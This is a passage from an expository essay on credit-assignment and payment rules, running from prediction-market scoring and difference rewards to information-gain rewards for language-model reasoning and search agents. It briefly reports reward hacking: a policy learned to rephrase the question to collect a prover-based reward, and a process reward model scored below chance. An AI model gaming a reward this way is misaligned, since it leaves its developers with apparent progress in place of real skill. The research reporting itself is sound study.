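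The probability agents set a starting probability through a market scoring rule. An information agent then reports her evidence in ordinary language, and each probability agent gets a turn to adjust the probability. This repeats until all the information agents have reported. After the election, each information agent earns the score of the probability the market reached after her report, minus the score of the probability just before it. The probability agents earn the usual market payments for their own changes.

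Conitzer gives the full procedure but doesn't analyze its incentives or test it. One weakness is that an information agent's payment depends on how well other people judge her evidence. Another is that the procedure can require many judgments. With ten reports, marginal payment in a fixed order needs 11 probabilities, while the Shapley value needs one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of reports. Pivotal payment also needs only 11, but ten of them require the judge to ignore one report, and people can't easily forget a report they have read. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the client can leave the report out of its input.

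### When traders wait or mislead

Participants in Hanson's market state probabilities instead of evidence, and they can trade more than once. Both features can keep information out of the price. The two observers of the coin tosses, for example, have no reason to move the market from 0.5, though together they know the answer.

Conitzer points out that a small change in the odds would remove this problem. Suppose the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The first observer will then move the probability to 0.51 if she saw heads and to 0.49 if she saw tails. The second observer can work out the first toss from the direction of the move, so he knows whether the tosses match and can move the probability to 1 or 0. If both coins landed heads, the first observer earns 0.020 and the second earns 0.673, even though the answer depended equally on both tosses.

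The first observer can earn much more by misleading the second. Suppose she saw heads but moves the probability to 0.49. The second observer, who also saw heads, concludes that she saw tails and moves it to 0.01. She can now tell that both coins landed heads, so she moves it to 0.99. She loses 0.020 on her first trade and gains 4.595 on her second, while he loses 3.892. The client pays 0.683 in total, the same as if the two had honestly moved the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, and his loss covers the rest of her profit. If he suspected a trick and ignored her first move, he would know only his own toss. Hanson acknowledges in a note that his argument for honest reporting ignores how one report may influence later ones.

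A trader can also gain by waiting. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a market with the log score in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. They can withhold information but can't lie. If Alice reveals her evidence at once, her expected payment is the information it carries about the event. If she waits until Bob has revealed his, her expected payment is the conditional mutual information, which counts only what her evidence adds to his. If they are the two advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, Alice should reveal her evidence at once, because it is worth 0.193 nats at the start but only 0.126 after Bob's. With the coin tosses, her evidence is worth nothing at the start and 0.693 nats after Bob's, so she should wait.

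Economists call pieces of information substitutes when each is worth less once the other is available, and complements when each is worth more. In the weather forecasting examples from *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017), a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close together. Chen and Waggoner proved that traders with clear substitutes hurry to reveal them in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by being the only one to change). With clear complements, they delay as long as possible. Bluffing follows a similar pattern. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) reports an earlier result that honest trading is an equilibrium when the event itself generates the traders' signals. If the signals are independent of each other, as coin tosses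 are, traders can profit by bluffing.

Chen and Waggoner show that a client can't always find a scoring rule that turns the given evidence into substitutes. Paying for marginal information in a market therefore works best for partly overlapping evidence and worst for evidence that is useful only in combination. Timing isn't a problem under the five payment rules that Conitzer compares, because the agents all report their evidence at the same time.

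### Difference rewards for learning agents

Pivotal payment also appears in research on training many programs to pursue one goal. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer studied groups in which each program learns to increase its own reward, while the designer cares about the performance of the whole group, G. Rewarding every program with G is equivalent to equal group payment. It encourages actions that help the group, but each program can barely detect the effect of its own actions. Suppose 100 programs each add 1 to G or subtract 1 at random. A program's own choice changes G by 2, but the combined effect of the other 99 typically varies by about 10 in either direction.

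Wolpert and Tumer instead use what researchers now call a difference reward:

reward = G − G with this program's action replaced by a fixed one

Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. If the fixed action is to do nothing, the reward is a pivotal payment. The program can't influence the subtracted term, so any action that raises its reward also raises G. In the example with 100 programs, the subtraction removes the other 99 programs' contributions from the program's reward. Conitzer subtracts the term to avoid paying people who add nothing, while Wolpert and Tumer subtract it to remove noise. Parkes combined the two approaches in a payment rule meant to be truthful and easy for simple programs to learn from.

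*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier paper on the same approach, tested the idea on programs that each choose a night of the week to visit a bar. An evening is enjoyable only if the bar is neither too empty nor too crowded. Groups trained with the difference reward reached the best possible attendance pattern. Groups trained with a conventional reward did poorly and got worse as the programs learned.

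*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to pairs of language models. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward starts from the score of this joint answer minus the score of the Solver's unaided answer. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker gets no reward. Because the difference measures a marginal contribution to accuracy, raising the Solver's chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent yields 0.03 on average, while raising it from 10 to 40 per cent yields 0.30, although the information gain is the same.

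On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the difference reward beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four language models, or 5 to 11 more correct answers. Other results were mixed. On the AMC23 set, one model's pair improved its score from 25 to 35 per cent, while another's fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run and the difference reward used more computation.

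The subtraction itself may also add little. Li and colleagues prove that it can reduce noise compared with a reward that has no baseline, but GRPO, the training algorithm in this comparison, already cancels anything that is the same for every attempt at a question, such as the Solver's average score without help. The subtraction then contributes only the luck of individual unaided answers, which adds noise. Li and colleagues adjust the reward further before training, so their results don't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

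In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a message instead of removing it. Their system, C3, records everything the agents read, so it can return to any point in a run. It samples several messages that the same agent might have written there, lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one, and compares the results. They object that a Solver with an empty message is in a situation it would not normally face, so removal measures the value of having a Thinker at all. Using an empty message as the baseline doesn't change the ranking of messages written at the same point, but it can distort comparisons between agents. C3 measures a message against what that agent usually writes, so an agent that always wrote the same excellent message would get no credit. This is acceptable in training, where only differences matter, but it would be a poor way to pay a contributor.

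Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team based on Qwen3-4B five times with each method. C3 reached 82.8 per cent on MATH500, against 74.5 per cent for a method that gave both agents the same score for each run. On GSM8K both methods reached 93.4 per cent. These tests limited the models to 512 tokens. Another comparison used a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method. There, C3 raised the original model's average score over four test sets by 2.26 points, and a method that predicts the value of each message raised it by 1.17. The evidence for C3 is stronger than the evidence for removal, but the size of C3's advantage may depend on the 512-token limit.

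C3 is harder to use with larger teams. To check whether it ranked messages consistently, Chen and colleagues split the repeated runs into two halves and compared the rankings. For the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in a team of two but only 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the first message in the long chain made little difference to the final answer. They did not train the larger teams. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the method also needs more computation as the length of the run and the number of messages increase.

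## The case for rewarding correct answers that most others miss

Rewarding members for their marginal contribution requires working out what the group would have concluded without each of them. A simpler rule rewards a member for being right when most of the others are wrong, and it requires only the members' answers and the correct answer. Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, tested this rule in a mathematical model of a voting crowd to learn how a group can stay diverse when people tend to copy whoever is doing well.

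### The factor-voting model

A question in the model has two possible answers, +1 and −1. It might ask, for example, whether national output will rise above its trend next year. The answer depends on n independent factors, x₁ to xₙ, each of which is also +1 or −1. Each factor has a positive weight β that measures its importance:

answer = sign of (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ)

Each agent can watch only one factor and votes for the value it sees. If ρᵢ is the share of agents who watch factor i, the group's answer is the sign of ρ₁x₁ + ρ₂x₂ + … + ρₙxₙ. The group is therefore always right if these shares are proportional to the factors' weights, but no agent knows the weights.

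Once the truth is known, an agent who voted correctly earns f(z), where z is the share of agents who voted the same way. An agent who voted wrongly earns nothing. Mann and Helbing compare three rewards:

- Binary: f = 1. This is an ordinary accuracy reward.
- Market: f = 1/z. Everyone who was right takes an equal share of a fixed pot.
- Minority: f = 1 if z is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Agents then imitate others who earn more. The share watching each factor changes at this rate:

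change in ρᵢ = ρᵢ × (average reward for watching factor i − average reward of all agents)

### A case with three factors

Suppose three factors have equal weight, so the answer is whatever most of them show. The group is always right if the agents divide evenly among the factors, but it is right 75 per cent of the time if they all watch factor 1.

Now let one agent leave the crowd and watch factor 2. The four rows of the table are equally likely.

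| Factors that agree with factor 1 | Crowd | Switcher | Minority reward to the switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 only | right | right | 0 |
| 3 only | right | wrong | 0 |
| neither | wrong | right | 1 |

The switcher is right in three rows out of four, the same as the crowd, so she gains nothing by switching under the binary reward. Under the minority reward, she earns 1 a quarter of the time, while the crowd earns nothing because it is the majority whenever it is right.

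Other agents will therefore copy her. If a few also try factor 3, agents keep leaving factor 1 until fewer than half of them watch it. Then any two factors that agree decide the vote, so the group is always right and nobody earns anything. This doesn't require an even split.

The market reward also breaks up this crowd, because the switcher receives the whole reward in the last row. It works less well only when there are many factors and they differ in importance.

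### Results with up to 10,000 factors

Mann and Helbing simulated questions with between 3 and 10,000 factors, with weights drawn from a uniform distribution. With fewer than ten factors, group accuracy was above 90 per cent under every reward. The table shows the results for 10,000 factors. Its binary figure was calculated from the weights, and the "none" row is a comparison in which agents divide equally and never move.

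| Reward | Where agents end up | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | almost all on the most important factor | about 51% |
| Market | on the top 10% of factors, more on the more important ones | about 65% |
| None | equally on every factor | about 80% |
| Minority | on every factor, in proportion to its importance | close to 100% |

How attention is spread across the factors explains these accuracies. With many factors, the chance that the group is right is approximately 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the list of weights and the list of attention shares. The angle is zero when attention is proportional to the weights. When attention is equal across factors, the angle is 30° and the accuracy is 83 per cent. When agents watch only about the top tenth of factors, the angle is roughly 60° and the accuracy is 67 per cent.

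A rough calculation also shows why the market reward leaves most factors unwatched. Among 10,000 factors, even the most important one matches the answer only 50.7 per cent of the time, so an agent watching it earns about 1.4 per cent more than one watching a worthless factor. Agents who watch the same factor always split the reward with each other, but if 1 per cent of all agents watch a factor, its reward falls by only about 1 per cent. The entire population can therefore spread across the top 12 per cent of factors before the reward for watching them falls to what a lone agent could earn on a less important one.

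The minority reward instead depends on the group's errors. Suppose attention matches the weights, and then a few agents move from factor j to factor i. The group then errs only when the two factors disagree, the rest of the vote is nearly tied and the extra votes for i tip it the wrong way. In every such case, agents watching j are right, those watching i are wrong, and the others are right about half the time. Agents on j therefore earn the most and agents on i earn nothing, so attention shifts back to j. The cutoff has to be one half because that is where the group's answer changes. Moving the cutoff to 40 or 60 per cent lowered accuracy.

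Mann and Helbing's model doesn't establish their conclusion that real markets probably neglect many minor sources of information, because its agents each see one factor and cast equal votes. A trader can bet more when she is more confident and combine her evidence with the current price, and under a market scoring rule she would state a probability. The result for equal attention is more general, and suggests that on a complicated question, leaving out many minor factors can do more harm than weighting them badly.

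### How much depends on the assumptions

Real sources of information often overlap, as newspapers with the same political slant do. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Mann and Helbing (2016) show that the ideal spread of attention remains stable when factors are correlated, provided the number of effectively independent factors is still large. Their proof doesn't cover every way attention could drift from the ideal, but the simulations reached nearly the same spread from two very different starting points.

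The near-perfect accuracy also requires many more agents than factors. In smaller populations, the minority reward still did better than the other rewards on questions with up to ten times as many factors as agents. That analysis assumed that each agent moves to whichever factor gives it the highest reward, given the other agents' choices.

A more practical difficulty is that the reward disappears as the group improves. If a group is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent can earn a reward on at most one question in a hundred, and would need a long record to learn which factors earn rewards. The simulations avoided this by giving every agent the exact average reward for its factor and by rescaling rewards so that the population's average stayed at one. Mann and Helbing expect agents to move on to unsolved questions once the rewards run out. If watching a factor takes effort, however, agents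 would also stop watching the factors that keep the group right, unless the group was wrong often enough for the rewards to justify that effort.

The rule also works only if there is a correct answer and someone eventually learns it, so it can't be used for matters of taste or for questions that nobody will ever settle.

### When factors work only in combination

The model assumes that each factor pushes the answer in a fixed direction. The earlier example of predicting whether two coin tosses match breaks this assumption, because heads on one coin favors a match only if the other coin also shows heads. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) show in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* that a single vote cannot solve such problems, whatever the reward.

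The results of the two coins are x₁ and x₂, with heads as +1 and tails as −1. If each agent watches one coin or always gives the same opinion, the total vote is ax₁ + bx₂ + c. The total must be positive for two heads and for two tails, and adding those two totals gives 2c, so c must be positive. The total must be negative for both mixed results, and adding those totals also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c meets both conditions.

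Voting in two stages removes the problem. Suppose one group votes yes only when both coins are heads, a second votes yes only when both are tails, and a third always votes yes. A majority of the three groups then votes yes exactly when the coins match.

Wang and colleagues wanted such groups to arise through imitation, so they first tried a reward they call feedback, which multiplies an agent's opinion by the group's error. When all opinions have the same size, imitation leads to the same result under this reward as under the minority reward. Feedback worked for a single vote on problems where each factor has a fixed direction. In a two-stage population on problems like the coin example, it did no better than chance, because it also rewarded agents whose own group had no effect on the mistake.

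Their solution rewards an agent for being right when the population is wrong only if her opinion could have changed her own group's verdict. The same rule penalises an agent who was wrong in that position. With about 10,000 agents in 101 groups, accuracy reached 92 to 97 per cent on four problems with two factors each. On a harder problem with six factors, the best two-stage arrangement reached 57 per cent, while three stages reached 87. These are simulations with very simple agents, but they suggest that once votes pass through several stages, a reward for accurate dissent must again take account of marginal contribution. Each added stage also makes the reward rarer and learning slower.

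### Agents who choose how to vote

Mann and Helbing's agents choose what to watch but always vote for what they see. A strategic agent would sometimes vote against what she sees. Suppose everyone believes there is a 0.7 chance of rain, and an agent expects most of the others to vote for rain. Voting for rain can't earn her a minority reward, while voting for dry weather has a 0.3 chance of earning one, so she does best to vote against her own belief. If everyone reasoned like this, the vote would settle near an even split, and people could no longer tell from it that rain was likely. The minority reward is therefore not incentive compatible for agents who can predict the majority.

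Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, object that people can't aim for a minority view without knowing which view that is, and that seeing other people's answers may make them conform. People who reason about their rewards need to know which view is in the minority, but imitators in the model don't, because they only copy whoever earns more.

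*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) addresses both problems for agents who choose between A and B one after another. Each agent sees all the earlier choices and has a private clue. The clues vary in strength, and in the main example they point to the correct option two times in three.

Under an accuracy reward, a rational agent combines her own clue with the earlier choices. In Mann's model, the second agent is then right 89 per cent of the time if the first was right, but only 35 per cent of the time if the first was wrong. This makes her right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent from her own clue alone. But the majority becomes less reliable, because the agents tend to make the same mistakes. A majority of three agents is right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent if each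 had followed only her own clue. Mann finds that the loss is greater in larger groups, where a few early mistakes can mislead everyone who chooses later. A majority of 25 agents would be right 95.8 per cent of the time if each followed only her own clue.

His remedy is to reduce the reward for an option each time someone chooses it:

reward for a correct choice = 1/Qᵃ

Here *a* is the number of earlier agents who chose the same option, and *Q* is the odds that an agent is right when choosing alone. If clues are right two times in three, *Q* is 2, so the reward halves with every earlier choice of that option. If two agents have chosen A and none has chosen B, their choices make A four times as likely as B. An agent whose own clue is neutral therefore gives A a 0.8 chance of being correct. On average, choosing A would earn her 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and choosing B would earn her 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Even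 a slight clue would decide her choice, so every agent follows her own clue, and the majority is as accurate as if nobody had seen anyone else's choice. The total reward never exceeds 2, however many agents take part.

An agent with a weak clue for B will choose B here even though she thinks A is more likely. Her vote reveals her own clue rather than her overall belief. This helps the majority vote because the count already includes the earlier agents' clues. The group's decisions improve, but each agent's accuracy falls back to 67 per cent.

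Mann also found that if the designer doesn't know Q, a penalty somewhat weaker or stronger than the ideal still beats a pure accuracy reward. The margin for error is wider when questions are easier or groups are larger, and narrow when a lone agent does little better than chance. A penalty that is much too strong makes the majority less accurate than no penalty at all. The result also assumes that the clues are independent and not systematically misleading. If all the agents rely on the same false report, following their own clues won't help.

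The reward must also depend on being right. If the designer rewarded rarity alone, an agent who saw two earlier choices of A would get 1 for choosing B and 0.25 for choosing A, whatever her clue. She would always choose B, so the group would learn nothing from her vote. Mann cites political punditry as a field where people compete for attention but rarely have to make predictions that could prove false.

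## The case for rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely

A vote or a forecast can be scored as a whole, but a chain of thought has many steps, and an accuracy reward gives them all the same credit. Training therefore makes irrelevant steps more likely when the answer is right, and good steps less likely when a mistake in the last line leads to a wrong answer.

Some researchers would instead reward reasoning for its information gain, or how much more likely it makes the right answer. This reward works on any text, not only on questions with known answers, because the next word in a document can serve as the right answer.

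### Rewarding thoughts about ordinary text

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning normally comes later. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, designed RLP (reinforcement as a pretraining objective) to use reinforcement learning in the last phase of pretraining.

RLP picks one position at random in a document and shows the model only the text before it. One of the paper's examples is a news item about a school ornament competition that breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model writes a thought about what might come next, in this case that the article will probably add a detail such as what the winners receive. The algorithm then scores the true next token with and without the thought:

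reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the model in training and p̄ is the slowly updated copy that predicts without a thought.

For each position, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the algorithm compares each thought's reward with the group's average, much as GRPO does with answers. Sometimes all the thoughts make the prediction worse. In the paper's example, four equally likely thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, and one update raises the probability of the last from 25 to 29 per cent. That thought still makes the prediction worse, but the average reward rises because the model writes the more harmful ones less often.

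After every training step, the copy's weights are set to 99.9 per cent of their old values plus 0.1 per cent of the current model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this speed so that the copy neither falls too far behind the model nor follows it so closely that the rewards shrink to zero. They tried four speeds and got average test scores between 38.82 and 39.54. But the copy's prediction cancels within each group of 16 thoughts, so these differences are probably due to chance and give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

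Because the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, a thought can't get a higher average reward by making the model overconfident. Suppose the next word is "rises" 80 per cent of the time and "falls" the rest, and the copy gives each a probability of 0.5. A thought that moves the model to 0.7 and 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.167 nats. A thought that makes the model 99 per cent sure of "rises" favors the right word four times in five, but its average reward is -0.236 nats because the penalty is so large when "falls" comes next.

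Strictly speaking, these thoughts add no information about the next token. The model writes them from the preceding text without seeing that token, so a reader who already made perfect use of the text would learn nothing from them. One of the paper's proofs relies on this independence. The reward measures how much a thought helps this particular model use what it has already read.

### What RLP training achieved

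Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against continued pretraining, which is more ordinary next-token training on the same text. They then gave every model the same post-training, first on worked solutions and then with RLVR on 7,500 mathematics problems. They also applied RLP to a partly trained version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano model. The table shows the overall average percentage score on eight test sets for the smaller model and seven for the larger.

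| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, original | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| 1.7B, continued pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| 1.7B, RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
| 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| 12B, RLP | 61.32 | 68.09 |

The paper's abstract reports a 19 per cent improvement for the smaller model, which is a relative figure, since the score rose by 5.71 points from 30.32. It also reports a 23 per cent rise in the larger model's science average, but that figure is in points.

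The overall average combines one mathematics average with two science averages, so science has twice the weight. For the 1.7B models, the mathematics average also divides the sum of five scores by six, which lowers every model's average. A plain average of the eight test sets is 31.20 for the original model, 35.08 after continued pretraining and 38.68 after RLP. By that measure, RLP leads continued pretraining by 3.6 points instead of 5.2.

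Much of that lead exists because continued pretraining lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 50.08 to 41.95. RLP raised it to 56.14. RLP was ahead by only 1.2 points on average across the five mathematics sets.

The 12B model's gain of 18.5 points is harder to interpret. RLP was applied for 250 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 19.8 trillion, while the comparison model was trained on the full 20 trillion. The comparison model scored 25.25 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, about what guessing would achieve. Some of RLP's gain may therefore come from teaching the model to reason before it picks an option. Ordinary post-training also teaches this, and after both models had received it, the lead was only 2.8 points.

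RLP lowered the 12B model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 70.63 to 57.19, and its score on MATH500 from 79.95 to 78.68. After post-training, the RLP model scored higher than the comparison model on both. But it scored lower on two science tests when the researchers sampled answers instead of always taking the model's most likely next token. It scored 66.96 on MMLU-Pro and 49.62 on GPQA, while the comparison model scored 73.21 and 52.15.

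### Matching the computing

In the table, RLP and continued pretraining used the same billion tokens of text for the 1.7B model, but RLP used far more computing because the model also wrote 16 thoughts for every document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment with 170 million tokens from a set of reasoning questions. RLP averaged 43.36. Continued pretraining averaged 35.01 on the same 170 million tokens and 38.04 on 6 billion, which the researchers estimate took as much computing as RLP. These averages omit AIME25, the hardest mathematics set, so they aren't comparable with the table.

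They arrived at 6 billion by counting each token the model processed while writing thoughts as a token of training text. They call this an upper bound on the computing RLP used, because writing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one. But the algorithm writes each thought and then also trains on it, so by the same estimate a thought token takes a third more computing than a token of training text. RLP may therefore have used computing equivalent to training on closer to 8 billion tokens. This probably doesn't change the result. Using 35 times as much text raised the score from continued pretraining by only 3 points, so another third is unlikely to close a gap of more than 5 points.

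Like RLP, an earlier method called reinforcement pretraining (RPT) has the model think before predicting a token, but it rewards the model only if the predicted token is correct. When the two methods rewarded the same number of tokens, the RLP model scored 45.95 in mathematics and the RPT model 36.66, only 0.7 points above the untrained model. In another test, where RPT could reward many more tokens, RLP's lead in mathematics was only 2.1 points. Unlike RLP, RPT uses a second model to select hard tokens, so neither test isolates the effect of the reward.

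RLP works almost as well on ordinary web pages as on text written to teach reasoning. Training on web pages gave an average score of 42.13, compared with 43.36 for the reasoning questions and 34.19 for the untrained model. RLP also needs long thoughts. In a series of runs that started from an average of 34.03, a limit of 2,048 tokens per thought raised the score to 42.17, but a limit of 64 lowered it to 11.50. The model trained with the 64-token limit may have learned to cut its reasoning short on test problems as well.

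### Progress under a separate prover

RLP gives one reward to a whole thought, but a solution to a mathematics problem can have many steps, and a designer may want to know which of them helped. One approach is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. To produce training examples without human graders, researchers usually have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and record how often it reaches the correct answer.

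Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that this success rate is the wrong thing to reward, because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Suppose one partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success, and its possible next steps would change this to 0.70, 0.55 or 0.50. Another has a 0.30 chance, and its possible next steps would change this to 0.50, 0.35 or 0.25. A search that keeps the two steps with the highest resulting chances keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55, although the second lowered the chance from 0.60. It drops the step that raised the chance most, from 0.30 to 0.50.

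They reward the change instead:

progress = prover's chance of success after the step − prover's chance before it

The prover is a language model that tries to finish the solution. Progress is how much a step changes the prover's accuracy, not an information gain. In training, a step's total reward is the policy's own chance of success after the step plus a multiple of the prover's progress, so the policy is still rewarded for reaching the correct answer.

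The prover has to differ from the policy. Setlur and colleagues point out that if the policy serves as its own prover, training makes the same updates as with the accuracy reward alone. The prover also has to be moderately strong. A very strong prover can solve the problem after any step, and a very weak one fails after any step, so in both cases a step hardly changes the chance of success and progress is close to zero.

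Suppose the policy has a 0.3 chance of success after a good step and a 0.1 chance after a bad one. Letting the policy make K attempts and keep a correct solution if it finds one creates a stronger prover, which raises a chance of p to 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
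| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used provers of this kind to guide a search with Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Provers given four attempts worked better than those given two or 32. When the researchers rewarded each step by a strong prover's success rate after it, without subtracting the rate before it, the policy learned to only rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve it afterwards.

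The theory gives a lower limit on how much one training update improves the policy. This limit rises when the prover's progress varies more among the steps the policy might take, and falls when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps help. The prover doesn't have to be better than the policy at solving problems to meet either condition. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and 9B policies.

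Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone for both policies. The 2B policy also matched the outcome-trained policy's accuracy in a sixth of the training iterations. That comparison leaves out the training of the model that predicts progress, which needs many sampled completions. Using the same kind of model to guide search improved accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent over generating complete solutions and picking the one an outcome scorer rated highest.

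### Comparing the right answer with wrong ones

A language model can also score a step without finishing the solution. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, start from the information gain that a step gives about the correct answer, which is also known as pointwise mutual information. They then subtract the same quantity for wrong answers:

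step score = rise in log p(correct answer) − average rise in log p(wrong answer)

Each rise is the increase in an answer's likelihood when the reasoning step is added to the question. The four wrong answers are plausible mistakes, mostly sampled from the model.

The subtraction matters because a step can make wrong answers as well as the correct one more likely. For example, a step that establishes only that the answer is a whole number might raise the probability of the correct answer, 24, from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of a wrong answer, 26, by the same amount. The information gain is 0.693 nats, but the contrastive score is zero because the step doesn't help distinguish 24 from 26.

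Lee and colleagues used these scores to label 80,000 solutions and trained process reward models on the labels. They measured how often a model scored a correct step above an incorrect one. With the correct-answer term alone, the result was 0.419, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. With both terms, it was 0.765. They attribute the poor result to reward hacking. The test itself may also be a reason, because it counts every step after the first mistake as incorrect, so the incorrect steps tend to come late. A late step may make any final answer more likely because the solution is nearly finished.

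The next table compares four ways of labelling steps. Time and tokens are relative to the usual method, with eight completions per step. The last column is an average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution.

| Labels | Time | Tokens written | Correct step ranked higher | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of completions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.759 | 27.7 |
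| Progress under a prover | 1.17 | 2.38 | 0.757 | 36.6 |
| Contrastive score | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.765 | 34.6 |
| Contrastive, but completions for the first step | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.766 | 36.8 |

The contrastive score's main advantage is that it needs less compute. It ranks steps about as well as the other methods but is slightly worse than the prover method at finding the first mistake. Adding completions for the first step, where the contrastive score is noisy, removes that difference. The prover in this comparison was a single 1.5-billion-parameter model with four completions per step, so a better-chosen prover might have done better.

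The published formula compares each step with the question alone, so a step that repeats an earlier one earns the same score again. Measuring progress from everything written before the step, or from the best earlier step, would avoid rewarding the repetition. Lee and colleagues also present the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Their derivation assumes that the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1 after the step. The divergence is never negative and can be as large for a misleading step as for a helpful one, so the approximation fails for misleading steps, which should score lowest.

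Lee and colleagues used their reward models only to judge and select finished solutions, not to train a policy. Their results therefore don't show how reliable the score would remain if a model learned to raise it.

### Charging for information stored in the parameters

In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a step-level reward to get shorter reasoning as well as better answers. They first measured how much of a model's reasoning was useful by splitting the reasoning of two 1.5-billion-parameter models into up to 30 episodes, stopping it after each one and asking for an answer. On a set of 4,428 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 16 to 20 episodes and then declined. An accuracy reward doesn't discourage the extra episodes as long as the final answer is correct.

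Their reward for an episode has two parts:

reward = rise in the probability of a correct answer − β × rise in the information the parameters store about the context

The theory behind the first part concerns how much information the model's parameters carry about correct answers. Calculating this is impractical for a large model, so Wang and colleagues instead measure how much an episode raises the probability that the model answers correctly, which takes two passes through the model. An episode that raises that probability from 0.40 to 0.55 earns 0.15, while one that rechecks a settled result earns nothing.

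The second part is a penalty, with β set to 0.6, meant to stop the model from absorbing details of one problem that won't help with others. Wang and colleagues estimate it from a compressed version of the parameters, as roughly the square of how much the latest parameter change alters the log-probability of the episode's text. The method calls its first part "fitting information gain", but the only information it estimates directly is the information it penalizes in the second part.

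The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The length penalty is a simpler method that subtracts reward for long answers.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Accuracy reward (GRPO) | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Length penalty | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| Learning to Think | 57.8% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the accuracy reward is 2.8 points for one model and 3.2 for the other, although the figure in the paper's text is more than 3.7 per cent. The models also used about half as many tokens as they did when trained with the accuracy reward. The length penalty made both models less accurate than they were before training, so rewarding brevity alone would not have produced this result.

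The reason the method works is less clear. The model judges its own progress, and Setlur and colleagues' argument implies that this should add nothing to an accuracy reward. But they assume that the model finishes its reasoning before anyone checks its answer. Two passes through the model can measure only its chance of answering correctly if it stops reasoning at that point, so the reward favors episodes that make an early answer possible. Wang and colleagues report that removing the penalty also reduced performance, so both parts of the reward seem to contribute.

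## Rewarding searches and notes for what they add to an agent's knowledge

A search can give a language model facts it never had, whereas a thought can only help it use what it already has. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine. In each turn it writes a thought, sends a query and reads the results, until it answers the question in the last turn.

### Why the final answer teaches little

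An accuracy reward arrives only after the last turn, and under GRPO an agent learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail all five attempts 59 per cent of the time. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five attempts per question. All five failed on about 58 per cent of the questions at the start of training and on 10 per cent after 200 steps.

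In one of their examples, an agent is asked who directed the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture for 1994. In one attempt, the agent searched for that year's winner and found a page naming both *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, but then gave the producer's name. In another, it searched for "best picture movies" and found nothing useful. Both answers were wrong, so an accuracy reward gives the two searches the same credit. It also gives a search that found nothing useful in a successful attempt as much credit as the one that found the answer.

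Four designs from 2025 and 2026 reward the information itself. All four use the probability that the model being trained assigns to the correct answer, so they need that answer during training. They differ mainly in the baseline.

### What each baseline credits

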